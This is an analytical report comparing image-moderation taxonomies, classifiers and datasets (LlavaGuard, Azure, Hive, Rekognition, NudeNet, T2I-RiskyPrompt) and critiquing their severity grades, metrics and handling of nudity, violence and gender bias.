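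LlavaGuard's training data has explanations too, but a model wrote them. Helff and colleagues gave the model the policy along with the human rating and category and asked for a rationale, because explanations written without this guidance often ignored the policy. The rationales can train a classifier to refer to the rules. But because they justify decisions already made, they can't show that an annotator applied a different rule, as the reasons for explicit pornography do.

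### The policy as an input

LlavaGuard takes the policy as text, along with the picture, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. It works as follows:

1. A developer writes the policy. Each category has a list of things a picture should not show and a list of things it can show.
2. The developer gives the policy and a picture to LlavaGuard, which is a vision-language model, meaning a language model that can also process images.
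3. LlavaGuard returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a written rationale.
4. To change the rules, the developer moves an item from one list to the other, or declares that a whole category is allowed.

*LLAVAGUARD*, an earlier workshop paper by Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, includes a sample nudity policy that bars visible genitals and lists bare breasts among them. It permits artistic nudity only when none of these are visible. The imitation Botticelli would therefore be unsafe under this policy, but a museum could allow it by editing a line of the policy's text.

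Helff and colleagues use cannabis as their example because it is legal in some countries and not in others. For a picture of two people smoking it on a balcony, the correct output would be "unsafe", in the category for weapons and substance abuse, if the policy bars drug use, but "safe" if the policy allows everything in that category.

A model has to learn to follow the policy text instead of repeating the rating it saw most often in training. Helff and colleagues took pictures that annotators had rated unsafe, paired them with a policy that allowed the violated category, and changed the rating to safe. They call these samples policy exceptions. In other samples, they allowed up to three categories unrelated to the violation and left the rating as unsafe. Without these samples, a model could learn that any exemption in the policy means "safe". Only 3,242 of the 5,466 samples use the default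 policy, so the number of different pictures is probably closer to 3,200 than to 5,466.

To measure how well a model adapts, the researchers calculate the share of policy exceptions that it gets right, which they call the policy exception rate. They combine this rate with balanced accuracy:

policy exception score = 2 × rate × accuracy / (rate + accuracy)

The published results give the score and the accuracy, and the rate in the last column follows from the formula.

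| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | Policy exception score (%) | Policy exception rate (%), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 90.8 | 89.9 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 77.3 | 82 |
| ImageGuard | 71.0 | 27.0 | 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.3 | 66.9 | 100 |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. The correct label for every policy exception is "safe", so a model that labels everything safe gets all of them right. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about images, came close to doing that and found only 0.56% of the unsafe pictures. A model that labelled everything safe would have a balanced accuracy of 50% and a policy exception score of 2 × 100 × 50 / 150 = 66.7%. Scores should therefore be compared with 66.7%, and GPT-4o's 77.3% is only 10.6 points higher. LlavaGuard-7B's result is strong because the model also found 91.4% of the unsafe pictures. ImageGuard,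 which learned a single policy, labelled most of the exceptions unsafe.

The exceptions test only policies made more permissive by allowing a whole category. A school might instead want a stricter policy, such as a ban on all weapons that includes swords in museums. The score doesn't show whether LlavaGuard would apply such a policy correctly, or whether it would account for a single item moved from one list to the other. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators worked largely from the default policy and recommend that future datasets include human labels under several policies.

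### Likenesses, minors and copyright

A policy cannot help much with a harm that the taxonomy omits unless a developer notices the gap and writes a category for it. The four datasets have several such gaps.

| Dataset | Real people | Minors | Copyright and trademarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | No category | No separate category | No category |
| LlavaGuard | No category | No separate category | No category |
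| T2ISafety | Politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs, intellectuals | No separate category | Copyright and trademark infringement |
| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | Political leaders and public officials | No separate category | Logos and cartoon characters |

I2P's definition of inappropriate content helps explain the dataset's gaps. Schramowski and colleagues adopted an earlier definition of data that, if viewed directly, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". This definition covers harm to the viewer, but images can also harm other people. A fake nude of a colleague harms the colleague even if no viewer is offended, and a copied cartoon character harms the rights owner.

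Only two of the datasets cover real people, and both are limited to prominent ones. Neither has a category for a private person's likeness, so the picture that classmates made of the schoolboy in a dress could be labeled in T2ISafety only as bullying or humiliation, and only if the picture itself looked humiliating. Li and colleagues say deepfakes remain underexplored in their dataset.

The categories can be too broad when applied to images of prominent people. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, in the reasons it gives for its labels, classifies official portraits and press photographs of Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden as politically sensitive, and its keyword list for that category includes Abraham Lincoln. A portrait of Lincoln for a history lesson would therefore count as risky content. A company may have good reasons to refuse all pictures of politicians, but the number of such pictures a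 generator produces is a poor measure of how often its images deceive people.

Because these taxonomies have no separate category for minors, a researcher can't use their labels to measure how well a detector handles sexual pictures of minors. A guideline for sexual content can still forbid such pictures. T2ISafety has a category called "children", but only as an age group in its fairness measure.

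*T2I-RiskyPrompt* includes only part of what its copyright category names cover. Its cartoon characters come from Disney films (143 reference pictures) and Pokémon (60), and its logos belong to 200 large companies. A detector could do well by memorising these characters and still miss a protected character from a small publisher.

### Severity grades for text and pictures

Three of the four datasets have no severity grades. In the fourth, LlavaGuard, annotators rated each picture highly unsafe, moderately unsafe, barely safe or generally safe. The ratings show whether a picture violates the policy and how close it is to the borderline. The researchers added them because mistakes about pictures at the extremes usually do more damage. The ratings depend on the policy, so if a developer allows a category, a picture in it can go straight from highly unsafe to safe.

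Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each grade is meant to reflect how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. The service grades text from 0 to 7, but gives images only 0, 2, 4 or 6, which correspond to safe, low, medium and high. Images submitted together with text use the full scale. Developers can also request the shorter scale for text, which merges neighbouring grades, so 4 and 5 both become 4.

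Microsoft uses the same numbers to grade text and images but defines the grades separately for each medium, so a 4 for text and a 4 for a picture are not necessarily equally severe. The main definitions for self-harm follow, with the text grades merged into pairs.

| Grade | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Related terms in a general sense | Related imagery in a general sense, such as a parachute jump |
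| 2 | Acts described with limited graphic detail, or prejudiced opinions about self-harm | Acts shown with low gore |
| 4 | Mockery of victims, explicit death scenes, bullying or direct instructions | Moderately graphic imagery |
| 6 | Detailed suicide instructions, or praise of suicide | Explicit, detailed depictions with high gore |

The higher text grades depend mostly on what the writer does, such as mocking, instructing or praising, while the picture grades depend on how much gore is visible. The same difference between asserting and depicting separates the categories themselves. A clean line drawing that shows how to tie a noose contains no gore, so the main definitions for pictures give little reason to grade it above low. The same instructions in words could get a 6. But the definitions for pictures with text put instructions at the high level, so adding a caption to the drawing could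 raise its grade considerably.

The lower grades for hate are harder to interpret. Microsoft gives imagery from the "No Hate Speech" movement as an example of the low grade rather than the safe one, because the low grade covers positive as well as negative sentiment about identity groups. A developer who blocked every picture graded 2 or higher could therefore block posters against racism, which seem unlikely to have severe consequences. The scale seems to measure how closely a picture relates to the subject of hate at the lower grades, and how hateful it is only at the higher ones.

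### Why a confidence threshold misses the worst pictures

OpenAI's moderation tool returns confidence scores instead of severity grades, so the pictures with the highest scores may not include the worst ones. An example with invented numbers for 190 pictures scored by a self-harm classifier shows why.

| Pictures | Number | Confidence score | Real violations | Severity of the violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
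| Clear, low gore | 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 2 |
| Fairly clear, moderate gore | 50 | 0.70 | 35 | 4 |
| Dark or cropped, high gore | 40 | 0.40 | 16 | 6 |

The classifier in this example is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 95% of the pictures that score 0.95 are violations, and likewise for other scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 150 pictures and catches 130 violations, but none of the 16 most severe. With a threshold of 0.9, it blocks only the mildest group. With a threshold of 0.3, it catches all 146 violations, but false alarms rise to 44, from 20 at the 0.5 threshold.

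In real data, a classifier's confidence may rise with severity, because very explicit pictures are often easy to recognise. But confidence can be low when a severe picture is unclear, and users who want to get past a filter have a motive to obscure it. Conversely, a severity grade on its own doesn't show confidence, so a grade of 6 could come from a classifier that was nearly certain or one that barely preferred 6 to 0.

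The percentages in I2P are a third kind of number, because they measure how often a prompt produces inappropriate pictures, regardless of how severe the pictures are. If one prompt produces ten mildly shocking pictures out of ten and another produces one picture of torture out of ten, Schramowski and colleagues would record 100% for the first and 10% for the second. They also report an "expected maximum inappropriateness" of 96% for Stable Diffusion, which is also a frequency. If someone tries 25 of the prompts, the highest percentage for any one prompt is expected to be 96%.

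Frequencies measured by I2P's method and by *T2I-RiskyPrompt* are not directly comparable. The risk ratio in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* counts a prompt as successful if at least one of two pictures is risky. If each picture has a 50% chance of being risky, independently of the other, I2P's method gives 50% on average, and the risk ratio gives 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

A developer with both confidence and severity could multiply them to get an expected severity. In the example, this gives 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 for the mild group, 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 for the moderate group and 0.40 × 6 = 2.4 for the severe group, so reviewers would look at the moderate group first. The calculation treats a picture graded 6 as exactly three times as bad as one graded 2, but the scale only ranks them. If the developer thinks the severe pictures are ten times as bad as the mild ones and gives them a value of 20, their expected severity is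 8 and reviewers would look at them first.

### Comparing severity across categories

Comparing severity is even harder between categories. A company that filters each category separately can put off deciding whether a picture with high violence is as bad as one with high sexual content, but it has to decide once human reviewers share a single queue or somebody wants one safety score for a whole generator.

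The definitions of Azure's severity grades don't support comparing them across categories, although every category uses the same grades and Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. The grades rise with gore for violence and self-harm, with explicitness for sexual content, and with hostility towards a group for hate. "High" therefore means that a picture is near the top of its own category. The consequences also depend on the audience. An explicit picture of consenting adults may do no harm on a site for adults but a good deal of harm in an app for children, while antisemitic propaganda can harm people who never see it. Since Azure can assign several categories to one item, a developer may also have to decide whether a 4 for violence and a 4 for sexual content are worse than a single 6.

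Labels that say only safe or unsafe seem to avoid the problem, but they make a stronger assumption as soon as somebody averages them. Li and colleagues tested methods for removing unsafe concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. One was SLD, the method that Schramowski and colleagues had introduced along with I2P, which steers each picture away from unsafe concepts as the model generates it. Another was UCE, which edits the model itself. The overall score is the plain average of the safety rates for six kinds of harm:

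| Harm | SLD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.819 | 0.771 |
| Hate | 0.648 | 0.705 |
| Humiliation | 0.649 | 0.635 |
| Violence | 0.559 | 0.673 |
| Illegal activity | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| Disturbing content | 0.635 | 0.659 |
| Overall | 0.687 | 0.711 |

UCE ranks above SLD because every kind of harm has the same weight. SLD is better on sexual content by 0.048, but UCE is better on the other five kinds by a total of 0.188. Sexual content would have to count almost four times as much as each of the others (0.188 / 0.048 = 3.9) for SLD to rank above UCE. A company that runs a service for children might well choose such a weight.

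Splitting a category into more subcategories can also give it more weight in an average. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports an average risk ratio over its 14 subcategories. Four of these cover illegal activities and two cover pornography, so illegal activities count twice as much as pornography in the average, without any claim that they are twice as severe.

LlavaGuard's four ratings rely on the assumption that "moderately unsafe" means the same severity for a disaster scene as for animal cruelty. Confidence scores don't depend on such an assumption, but a developer who applies a threshold of 0.5 to every category introduces one by treating a missed fistfight and a missed suicide as equally serious errors.

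Researchers could gather evidence on how severity compares across categories by showing annotators pairs of images from different categories and asking which would do more harm in a particular setting. Without such evidence, reporting each category separately is safer. If an overall score is necessary, researchers should publish its weights and how much they can change before the ranking changes.

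## Sexual content and degrees of nudity

The sexual category in an image taxonomy usually combines nudity, suggestiveness, sexual activity and intent to arouse. These often occur together, but each can occur almost alone.

| Notion | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Which body parts that people usually cover are visible? | A nude model in a life-drawing class |
| Suggestiveness | Does the picture hint at sex without showing it? | A clothed couple closing a hotel-room door behind them |
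| Sexual activity | Does the picture show a sexual act? | A drawing of a couple under a sheet in a sex-education book |
| Intent to arouse | Did the maker mean to excite the viewer? | A photograph of bare feet for a fetish website |

Explicitness is the degree to which a picture shows sexual body parts or acts openly and in detail. A close-up of genitals in a medical textbook is highly explicit, even though it is not intended to arouse.

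Definitions of sexual content written for text, such as the one in OpenAI's moderation tool, tend to depend on whether the content is meant to arouse. A doctor's report and an erotic story describe the same organ very differently, so word choice usually makes a text's purpose clear. But a nude photograph from an anatomy lecture might look identical to one from a pornographic website. Most image classifiers mainly check for nudity because bare skin is easier to detect than purpose.

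Even a class named after intent may not measure intent. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the documentation of a commercial moderation service, describes a "sexual intent" class that covers nudity, sexual poses, and sexual activity that somebody has blurred, cropped or hidden behind a sticker. Some of its exemptions depend on a picture's history. For instance, a suggestive pose is exempt if the picture contained no nudity before it was edited. A classifier that receives only the edited picture can't check that, and a newly generated picture has no original.

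### What raises a picture's grade on Azure

The main entries for adults in Microsoft's definitions of Azure's four sexual grades are as follows.

| Grade | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sexual terms in education, news or medicine | Non-sexual nudity, clothing, kissing without tongue or nudity |
| Low | Sexual anatomy or sex scenes mentioned in fiction, personal experiences | Suggestive behaviour, fashion modelling, nudity in artwork |
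| Medium | Graphic descriptions of arousal or sex, adverts for sex toys | Nude or semi-nude people in scenes meant to arouse, partly hidden sex, pole dancing |
| High | Detailed descriptions of sex, offers of paid sex, sexual violence | Explicit and detailed sexual organs or acts, pornography, sex in artwork, voyeurism, rape |

Azure raises a picture's grade from safe to low when it is suggestive, even if it shows no more bare skin. A nude model in a drawing class could get a lower grade than a clothed model in a fashion advert. A medium grade requires a sexual scene, usually one meant to arouse, and a high grade depends on visible detail or a serious wrong, such as rape. Azure's grades depend less on nudity than those of most image classifiers, but the service has to infer a picture's purpose from things like pose and setting.

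Consent is even harder to infer from an image. On its 0-to-7 text scale, Microsoft rates descriptions of sadomasochism at 5 when consent is clear and at 6 when the acts are non-consensual. These levels correspond to medium and high on the shorter scale. A writer can state that both people agreed, but a picture of the same scene usually can't show this, and the people in a generated picture may not exist.

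Microsoft's grades for art are difficult to apply. It grades "nudity in artwork" as low but "soft nudity in artwork" as medium, and doesn't explain why the softer kind gets the higher grade. A generated imitation of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* could fit either entry, or count as safe because its nudity isn't sexual. "Sex in artwork" is high, so a centuries-old erotic print could get a higher grade than a photograph of partly hidden intercourse, which is medium.

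Microsoft describes the low blocking threshold as the "least restrictive setting", but it flags everything graded low or above, so a developer who chose it to allow more pictures would block the most.

### Counting body parts

NudeNet, a free detector from the developer group notAI-tech, labels body parts without judging purpose. It draws a box around each part it finds and returns a label with a confidence score. Of the 18 labels notAI-tech lists, two are for male and female faces, and the rest are for exposed or covered body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies.

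The list still treats men and women differently. Women's breasts and genitals have both an exposed and a covered label, but men's have only an exposed one. In an older version, notAI-tech also included suggestiveness by describing covered female genitals as "provocative, but covered". They are now labeled only as covered.

A count of body parts depends heavily on which parts the researcher includes. In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways to stop the image generator FLUX.1-dev from making sexual images. Their method, AHV-D&S, reduces the influence of risky words in the prompt as the image is generated. EA, the strongest of the six earlier methods they compared it with, retrains part of the generator. They used 100 explicitly sexual prompts and counted the body parts that NudeNet detected with a confidence score of at least 0.7.

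The paper gives percentages, which are consistent with 111 detections in the pictures from the unmodified generator. On that basis, the counts are:

| Exposed body part | Unmodified | EA | AHV-D&S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 45 | 24 | 20 |
| Buttocks | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Bellies | 28 | 28 | 19 |
| Armpits | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| Feet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 68 | 51 |

Bellies, armpits and feet made up 44% of the detections counted as sexual content before any defence was applied. AHV-D&S produced 17 fewer detections than EA. These body parts accounted for 11 of that difference, and exposed breasts and buttocks for the other six. A method could therefore improve its score considerably by covering people's bellies.

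Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of NudeNet's categories may not count as sexually explicit in every culture or setting, and they publish the figures for each body part so that readers can check. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) has the same problem. It breaks its "nudity removal rate" down into six labels, including one for bellies and one that combines areolas with armpits, so covering an armpit could count as the same improvement as covering an areola.

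### Named classes

Hive and Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service, use named classes that can describe clothing and actions as well as body parts. Hive's two broad classes are "NSFW" (not safe for work), for nudity and sex acts, and "suggestive", for milder pictures such as people in swimwear or a kiss with visible tongue. Its narrower classes include sexual activity, underwear and shirtless men. Hive's classifier scores these groups of classes independently, so one picture can score highly in several.

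Developers can use the narrow classes to make exceptions. In Hive's example, a service that accepts swimwear allows any picture that scores above 0.9 for both "suggestive" and "female swimwear", and flags other pictures that score above 0.9 for "suggestive". But this rule would also allow a picture of a man grabbing the breasts of a woman in a bikini, since it should score highly in both classes.

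Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has moved Rekognition towards labels that describe visible things. AWS (2024) announced 26 new labels and a third tier of categories. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* shows how the old labels correspond to the new ones:

| Old label | New label |
|---|---|
| Suggestive | Split between "Swimwear or Underwear" and "Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing" |
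| Barechested Male | Exposed Male Nipple |
| Sexual Situations | Kissing on the Lips |
| Illustrated Explicit Nudity | Explicit Nudity, with a separate marker for animated or illustrated content |

Annotators can check whether two people are kissing more easily than whether a situation is sexual. The new labels also separate how realistic a picture is from how sexual it is, which helps a service that allows drawings but not photographs. But a precise label may miss things a vague one caught, such as the clothed couple at the hotel-room door, who might count as a sexual situation but aren't kissing.

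### Rating explicitness from 1 to 5

Zhang and colleagues also asked three adults to rate how sexually explicit each picture seemed, from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (explicit sexual content). A 2 meant mildly suggestive content, a 3 meant "noticeable sexual implication or partial nudity", and a 4 meant "strong sexual content or clear nudity". Either nudity or sexual content was enough for a 3 or a 4, so a picture of the nude model in the drawing class could get a 4.

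The annotators rated the 300 pictures made from the 100 sexual prompts by the unmodified generator, EA and AHV-D&S. Their averaged ratings had an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, of 0.888. An ICC measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the pictures. The version in the paper, ICC(A,3), can be written as:

ICC(A,3) = P / (P + (A + E) / 3)

P is the variance between pictures. A is the variance between annotators, which is large if some of them give higher ratings overall than others. E is the remaining variance, such as disagreement about particular pictures. The formula divides by 3 because averaging three people's ratings partly cancels out their errors. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation comes from the pictures.

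The A in "ICC(A,3)" stands for absolute agreement. Suppose two annotators rate four pictures 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a third rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. All three rank the pictures identically, but the third always rates them one point higher. Then P is 1.67, A is 0.33 and E is 0, so the coefficient is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.33 / 3) = 0.94. A version that measured only consistency would give 1.

The 0.888 applies to the average of three people, not to one annotator's label. For a single rating, the same formula without the division by 3 gives:

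0.888 / (3 − 2 × 0.888) = 0.73

Given the spread of the published scores, one annotator's rating is typically off by roughly 0.8 points, which is most of the distance between "partial nudity" and "clear nudity". A dataset with one rating per picture would therefore have a reliability noticeably below 0.888.

The mix of pictures probably helped the annotators agree too. Two of the three versions of the generator had defences against sexual content, so the sample probably included both harmless and explicit pictures, which are easy to tell apart. The same annotators might agree much less about 300 pictures of swimwear. Three people with similar backgrounds could also agree with one another but not with people from elsewhere.

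Ratings of sexual content in text can be far less consistent. In *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016), annotators graded text excerpts on four levels and reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.13. This isn't directly comparable with the ICC, because kappa counts a one-step disagreement the same as a three-step one and isn't based on averaged ratings. But the correlation between pairs of annotators, which does take the size of disagreements into account, was also low, at just over 0.20. The scale may be partly responsible, because its second level was for content unsuitable for children or a professional setting, so annotators had to imagine an audience as well as judge the text.

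The explicitness ratings give some support to NudeNet's count, even though the count includes armpits. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the average rating fell to 68% of its original value with EA and 51% with AHV-D&S. NudeNet's detections fell to 61% and 46%. A body-part count can apparently rank generators correctly even if it is often wrong about individual pictures.

### Art, medicine and dress

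The written definitions give different results for some ordinary pictures. The table applies them literally, and the classifiers themselves may behave differently.

| Picture | Azure | Hive | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed couple kissing with closed mouths | Safe | Neither NSFW nor suggestive | Kissing on the Lips |
| Woman in a bikini | Safe, or low in a fashion shoot | Suggestive | Female Swimwear or Underwear |
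| Shirtless man | No specific rule | Suggestive | Exposed Male Nipple, under non-explicit nudity |
| Topless woman | Safe if the nudity is non-sexual | NSFW | Exposed Female Nipple, under explicit nudity |
| Imitation of the *Birth of Venus* | Safe, low or medium | NSFW, but not "realistic NSFW" | Explicit nudity, probably marked as illustrated |

**Classical art.** Hive's "realistic NSFW" class exempts classical paintings and sculptures, so a museum could filter on that class without losing its classical nudes. 0DIN's *Nude Imagery Rating System (NIRS)* grades pictures by artistic intent, realism and potential for offence. It places classical art at the second of five levels, just above abstract figures. A classical nude would probably get a 3 or a 4 for its nudity on the five-level scale that Zhang and colleagues used. The two scales measure different things, so a dataset that mixed their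 scores would make little sense.

An exemption for art also gives users an easy way to get nudity past a filter, since an image generator can make almost anything look like an oil painting. *ImageReward* (2023), which collected human preferences about generated pictures, allowed nudity if the prompt asked for artistic work but treated nudity in pictures of real people as a violation. Relying on the prompt works when the request is sincere, but users who only want nudity can also ask for an artistic style, such as Botticelli's.

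Hive's definitions don't mention breastfeeding, although they specify that an animal drinking from an udder isn't sexual. Under Hive's general rules, a breastfeeding picture is NSFW if the nipple is visible and suggestive if the baby's head hides it. Neither label describes the picture well, and Azure's exemption for non-sexual nudity suits it better, as long as the classifier recognises that the mother is breastfeeding.

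**Medical images.** A textbook drawing of genitals is NSFW under Hive's broad class but exempt from its "realistic NSFW" class. A photograph of a breast examination is not exempt, because it shows real nudity. A hospital that wanted to generate realistic training material would therefore need a rule based on the material's purpose.

**Swimwear and kissing.** Hive puts one-piece swimsuits and microbikinis in the same class, so a service can't use that class to allow one and block the other. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a safety classifier for images, singles out microbikinis and thongs but puts them in a class for "highly sexy content" that also covers kissing without exposed body parts, so a wedding photograph of a kiss could fall into it. Some of SafeVision's rules apply only to women, such as the one about covering their genitals or nipples.

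**Norms of dress.** Himba women in Namibia traditionally go bare-breasted. Hive would label a picture of a Himba woman at a market NSFW, and Rekognition would label it explicit, although her clothing is ordinary where she lives. People in stricter societies may object to pictures that these services treat as harmless. *ImageReward* notes that bare breasts are common in art but that many people consider them inappropriate, especially in a Chinese cultural setting.

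Narrow descriptive classes can help here because they let each service decide what to block. Hive has classes for miniskirts, cleavage and tight sportswear, though it leaves yoga pants out of its suggestive class. A service in a conservative country could block those classes, but Hive has no sexual class for uncovered hair. Its sexual classes also have no exception for traditional dress, so a developer who wanted to allow the picture of the Himba woman would have to allow other realistic pictures of bare breasts or use another classifier.

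### Gender bias in scores for "racy" images

Azure Vision, another Microsoft service, gives each picture an "adult" score and a "racy" score, both from 0 to 1. Microsoft defines racy pictures as sexually suggestive and often less explicit than adult ones. The definition includes no specific body parts, garments or poses, so what counts as racy depends largely on the people who labelled the training data.

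The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) found that AI tools rated photographs of women as more suggestive than those of men, particularly if they showed nipples, pregnant bellies or exercise. The journalists, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann, tested tools from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs, some of which showed people in underwear or medical tests with partial nudity. Her Circle, a website for women, reports that Microsoft's tool rated a picture of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence. According to Al Bawaba, the tools also classified some photographs from the US National Cancer Institute as sexual.

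Some of this gap arguably follows from the classification rules. AWS classes an exposed female nipple as explicit and an exposed male nipple as non-explicit, so a classifier that scores a topless woman higher than a topless man is working as its developers intended. Critics can object to that rule, as the Free the Nipple campaign does, but retraining the classifier on the same definitions wouldn't remove the difference in scores.

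A high score for a pregnant belly is harder to defend in this way. Hive's written rules put a man's bare abdomen in the shirtless class, which counts as suggestive, but have no equivalent for a woman's. If other companies' rules are similar, the high score probably comes from the training pictures or from annotators' habits, so better data could reduce the gap without changing the definitions.

The investigation's evidence about the effects on social media is weaker. The journalists said the algorithms may have suppressed many photographs of women, but a high score doesn't show that a platform hid a picture. The Story Exchange reports that pictures from Carolina Are, a pole-dance instructor, didn't appear under the hashtag #FemaleFitness. She said #MaleFitness was full of "oily dudes" whose pictures stayed visible. Her account is consistent with bias in the scores, though pole dancing may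 have triggered a separate rule.

Image generators could make the comparison more precise. A researcher could generate pairs of pictures with the same pose, lighting and clothing that differ only in the person's gender, then record both scores and whether they fall on opposite sides of the filter's threshold. A filter that blocks at 0.5 would allow both pictures if they scored 0.2 and 0.3, but would block one of them if they scored 0.45 and 0.55.

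### What adults can generate

Google doesn't allow adults to make sexually explicit pictures with the image generators on its business platform, Vertex AI. Google Cloud bases this on a general policy for generative AI, which also forbids non-consensual intimate imagery. Google Cloud's summary of the rules doesn't mention an exception for adult users.

The filter seems broader than the ban, because Google Cloud describes its sexual category as content that is "sexual in nature", which could include a suggestive picture that isn't explicit. The documentation doesn't define either phrase, so it's unclear whether an adult may generate an underwear advert or a nude in the style of Botticelli.

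A request for an image can fail because the model refuses it, a filter blocks the prompt, or a filter blocks the finished image. Google Cloud gives the filter blocks their own safety codes, but a refusal by the model usually comes back as a written reply with the status "STOP". A developer who counted only the safety codes would therefore underestimate how many requests failed. For example, a lingerie company trying to find out why so few of its adverts are generated could miss the model's refusals.

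OpenAI also treats sexual pictures as a category to block in its safety tests for Images 2.5, but those tests don't show how often an adult's request for an artistic nude would succeed.

Models that users can download are much harder to restrict. Zhang and colleagues gave 100 explicit prompts to the unmodified FLUX.1-dev, and the resulting images had an average explicitness rating of 3.70 out of 5. NudeNet found 45 exposed female breasts in them but no exposed genitals. The model may be poor at drawing genitals, or NudeNet may have missed some at the threshold of 0.7.

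## Violence, gore and disturbing images

Violence is an act meant to hurt or kill someone. Gore is visible damage to a body, such as an open wound or a severed limb. A picture of a man pressing a pillow over a sleeper's face is violent but has no gore, while open-heart surgery is gory but isn't violence, because the surgeon is trying to help. A disturbing picture, in the narrow sense, shocks or disgusts people without showing violence or gore, such as a picture of a face with teeth where the eyes should be.

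The most severe violent text often contains no gore. Microsoft's scale runs from 0 to 7, and it illustrates a 7 with a plan to phone a hospital with a bomb threat and install explosives there, which describes no injury. A sentence about lions fatally goring one another gets a 1. Descriptions with medium gore get a 4, instructions for hurting a particular person get a 5, and praise for extreme violence gets a 7. *BingoGuard* (2025), which presents a moderation tool for language models, has similar levels and puts medium gore on the same level as direct instructions to harm someone.

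Image taxonomies divide the subject differently. Lee and colleagues come closest to the distinction above, with one subcategory for non-graphic assaults and threats and another for gore. *ProGuard* (2025), a safety classifier for text and images, puts surgery, accidents and killings in one category, "blood-related disturbing content", and separates them only by subcategory. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* classes any visible blood as violence, so the heart surgery would count as violent.

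The disturbing category is the vaguest. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* splits it into terrifying content, such as grotesque figures, and other content that causes discomfort "without explicit violence or gore". The second kind includes decay, infestation, excrement and the clusters of small holes that some people can't bear to look at. But the category still includes gore, because the most common reason its annotators gave for the terrifying label, at 21%, was corpses and dismembered or incomplete bodies. *PromptGuard* (2025), a defence for image generators, defines disturbing content by the psychological distress it causes and also includes harassment and some hate. This definition doesn't exclude much, because almost any harmful picture distresses somebody.

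### Azure's grades for violent pictures

Microsoft lists several subjects under each of Azure's four severity levels for images. Sorting the main entries by subject makes the levels easier to compare.

| Grade | Injury and death | Weapons | Animals | Terrorist symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Wounds, scars, surgery | Toy guns, kitchen knives | Hunting as a sport | Symbols of no particular group |
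| Low | Light injuries, non-realistic corpses, funerals | Guns and blades on display or in use | Bullfighting | Non-realistic symbols, ISIS and al-Qaeda flags |
| Medium | Autopsies, crime scenes, domestic violence | Weapons used against a target | Slaughterhouses, hunted animals, animal abuse | No entry |
| High | Graphic injuries, dismemberment, decomposing corpses | Shootings | No entry | Terrorist groups and flags |

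Gore explains much of the ranking, but not all. A picture of a hunter with a rifle is rated safe, and one of a hunter with a dead deer is rated medium, even if the deer has hardly bled. Stalking and forced labour are rated high, although a picture of either may show no injury. Both are also in the top grade for text. A writer can state that a man has followed a woman for weeks, but a picture of them may show only two people on the same street.

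Microsoft's entries for terrorist flags seem to contradict each other. It gives ISIS and al-Qaeda flags as its example of the low grade but lists "Terrorist groups, and flags" under high. Perhaps a flag is low on its own and high when the picture also shows terrorists or a killing, since the example for the high grade is a killing by a group identifiable by its flags. Microsoft doesn't state this rule, so a developer who blocks medium and above can't tell from the definitions whether an ISIS flag would be blocked. The low grade also seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that severity reflects the consequences of showing the content. An ISIS recruitment poster with a flag and no blood could do more damage than a photograph of an autopsy, which is graded medium.

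### Hive's classes for blood, weapons and bodies

Hive has no overall grade for violence, only separate groups of classes for things like guns, knives, blood, corpses and fights. The blood group has three positive classes:

- "Very bloody" covers photographs of gunshot wounds, stab wounds, deep cuts and profuse nosebleeds.
- "A little bloody" covers photographs of scrapes, stitches and scar tissue.
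- "Other blood" covers animal blood, medical blood, drawn blood and obviously fake blood.

Hive would probably label the boxer resting between rounds "a little bloody". It wouldn't label him as fighting, even in mid-punch, because it exempts boxing. A man with a badly broken leg but no visible blood would get none of the three blood labels.

The weapon classes are narrow too. Axes, spears and chainsaws don't count as knives, and grenades and rocket launchers don't count as guns. A developer who relied on these two groups to find weapons would miss all five.

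Hive's treatment of drawings and animations varies from one group to the next:

| Subject | What happens to a drawn or animated version |
|---|---|
| Guns, corpses | It gets a class of its own, such as "animated gun" |
| Blood | It goes into "other blood" |
| Knives, fights, animal abuse | Hive doesn't flag it |
| Hanging, emaciated bodies, self-harm | It gets the same class as a photograph |

A cartoon of one man stabbing another would therefore get no knife or fight label. If the victim survives, the only label left is "other blood", which also covers a bag of donated blood. Blocking that label to stop violent cartoons would also block blood drive posters that show such a bag.

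It's also unclear where a photorealistic generated picture belongs. Hive defines many of these classes in terms of photographs, and a generated picture isn't a photograph. Its general notes mention photographs and photorealistic images together, as if they were equivalent, but its gun classes put "photorealistic art" with animated guns.

### What makes a violent picture worse

These definitions grade images by the amount of damage, the realism and the context. Azure grades a light injury as low and a dismemberment as high. A body at a crime scene is medium, but a "non-realistic corpse" is low. Because of context, a surgeon's incision is safe, while a similar cut made by an attacker could be high.

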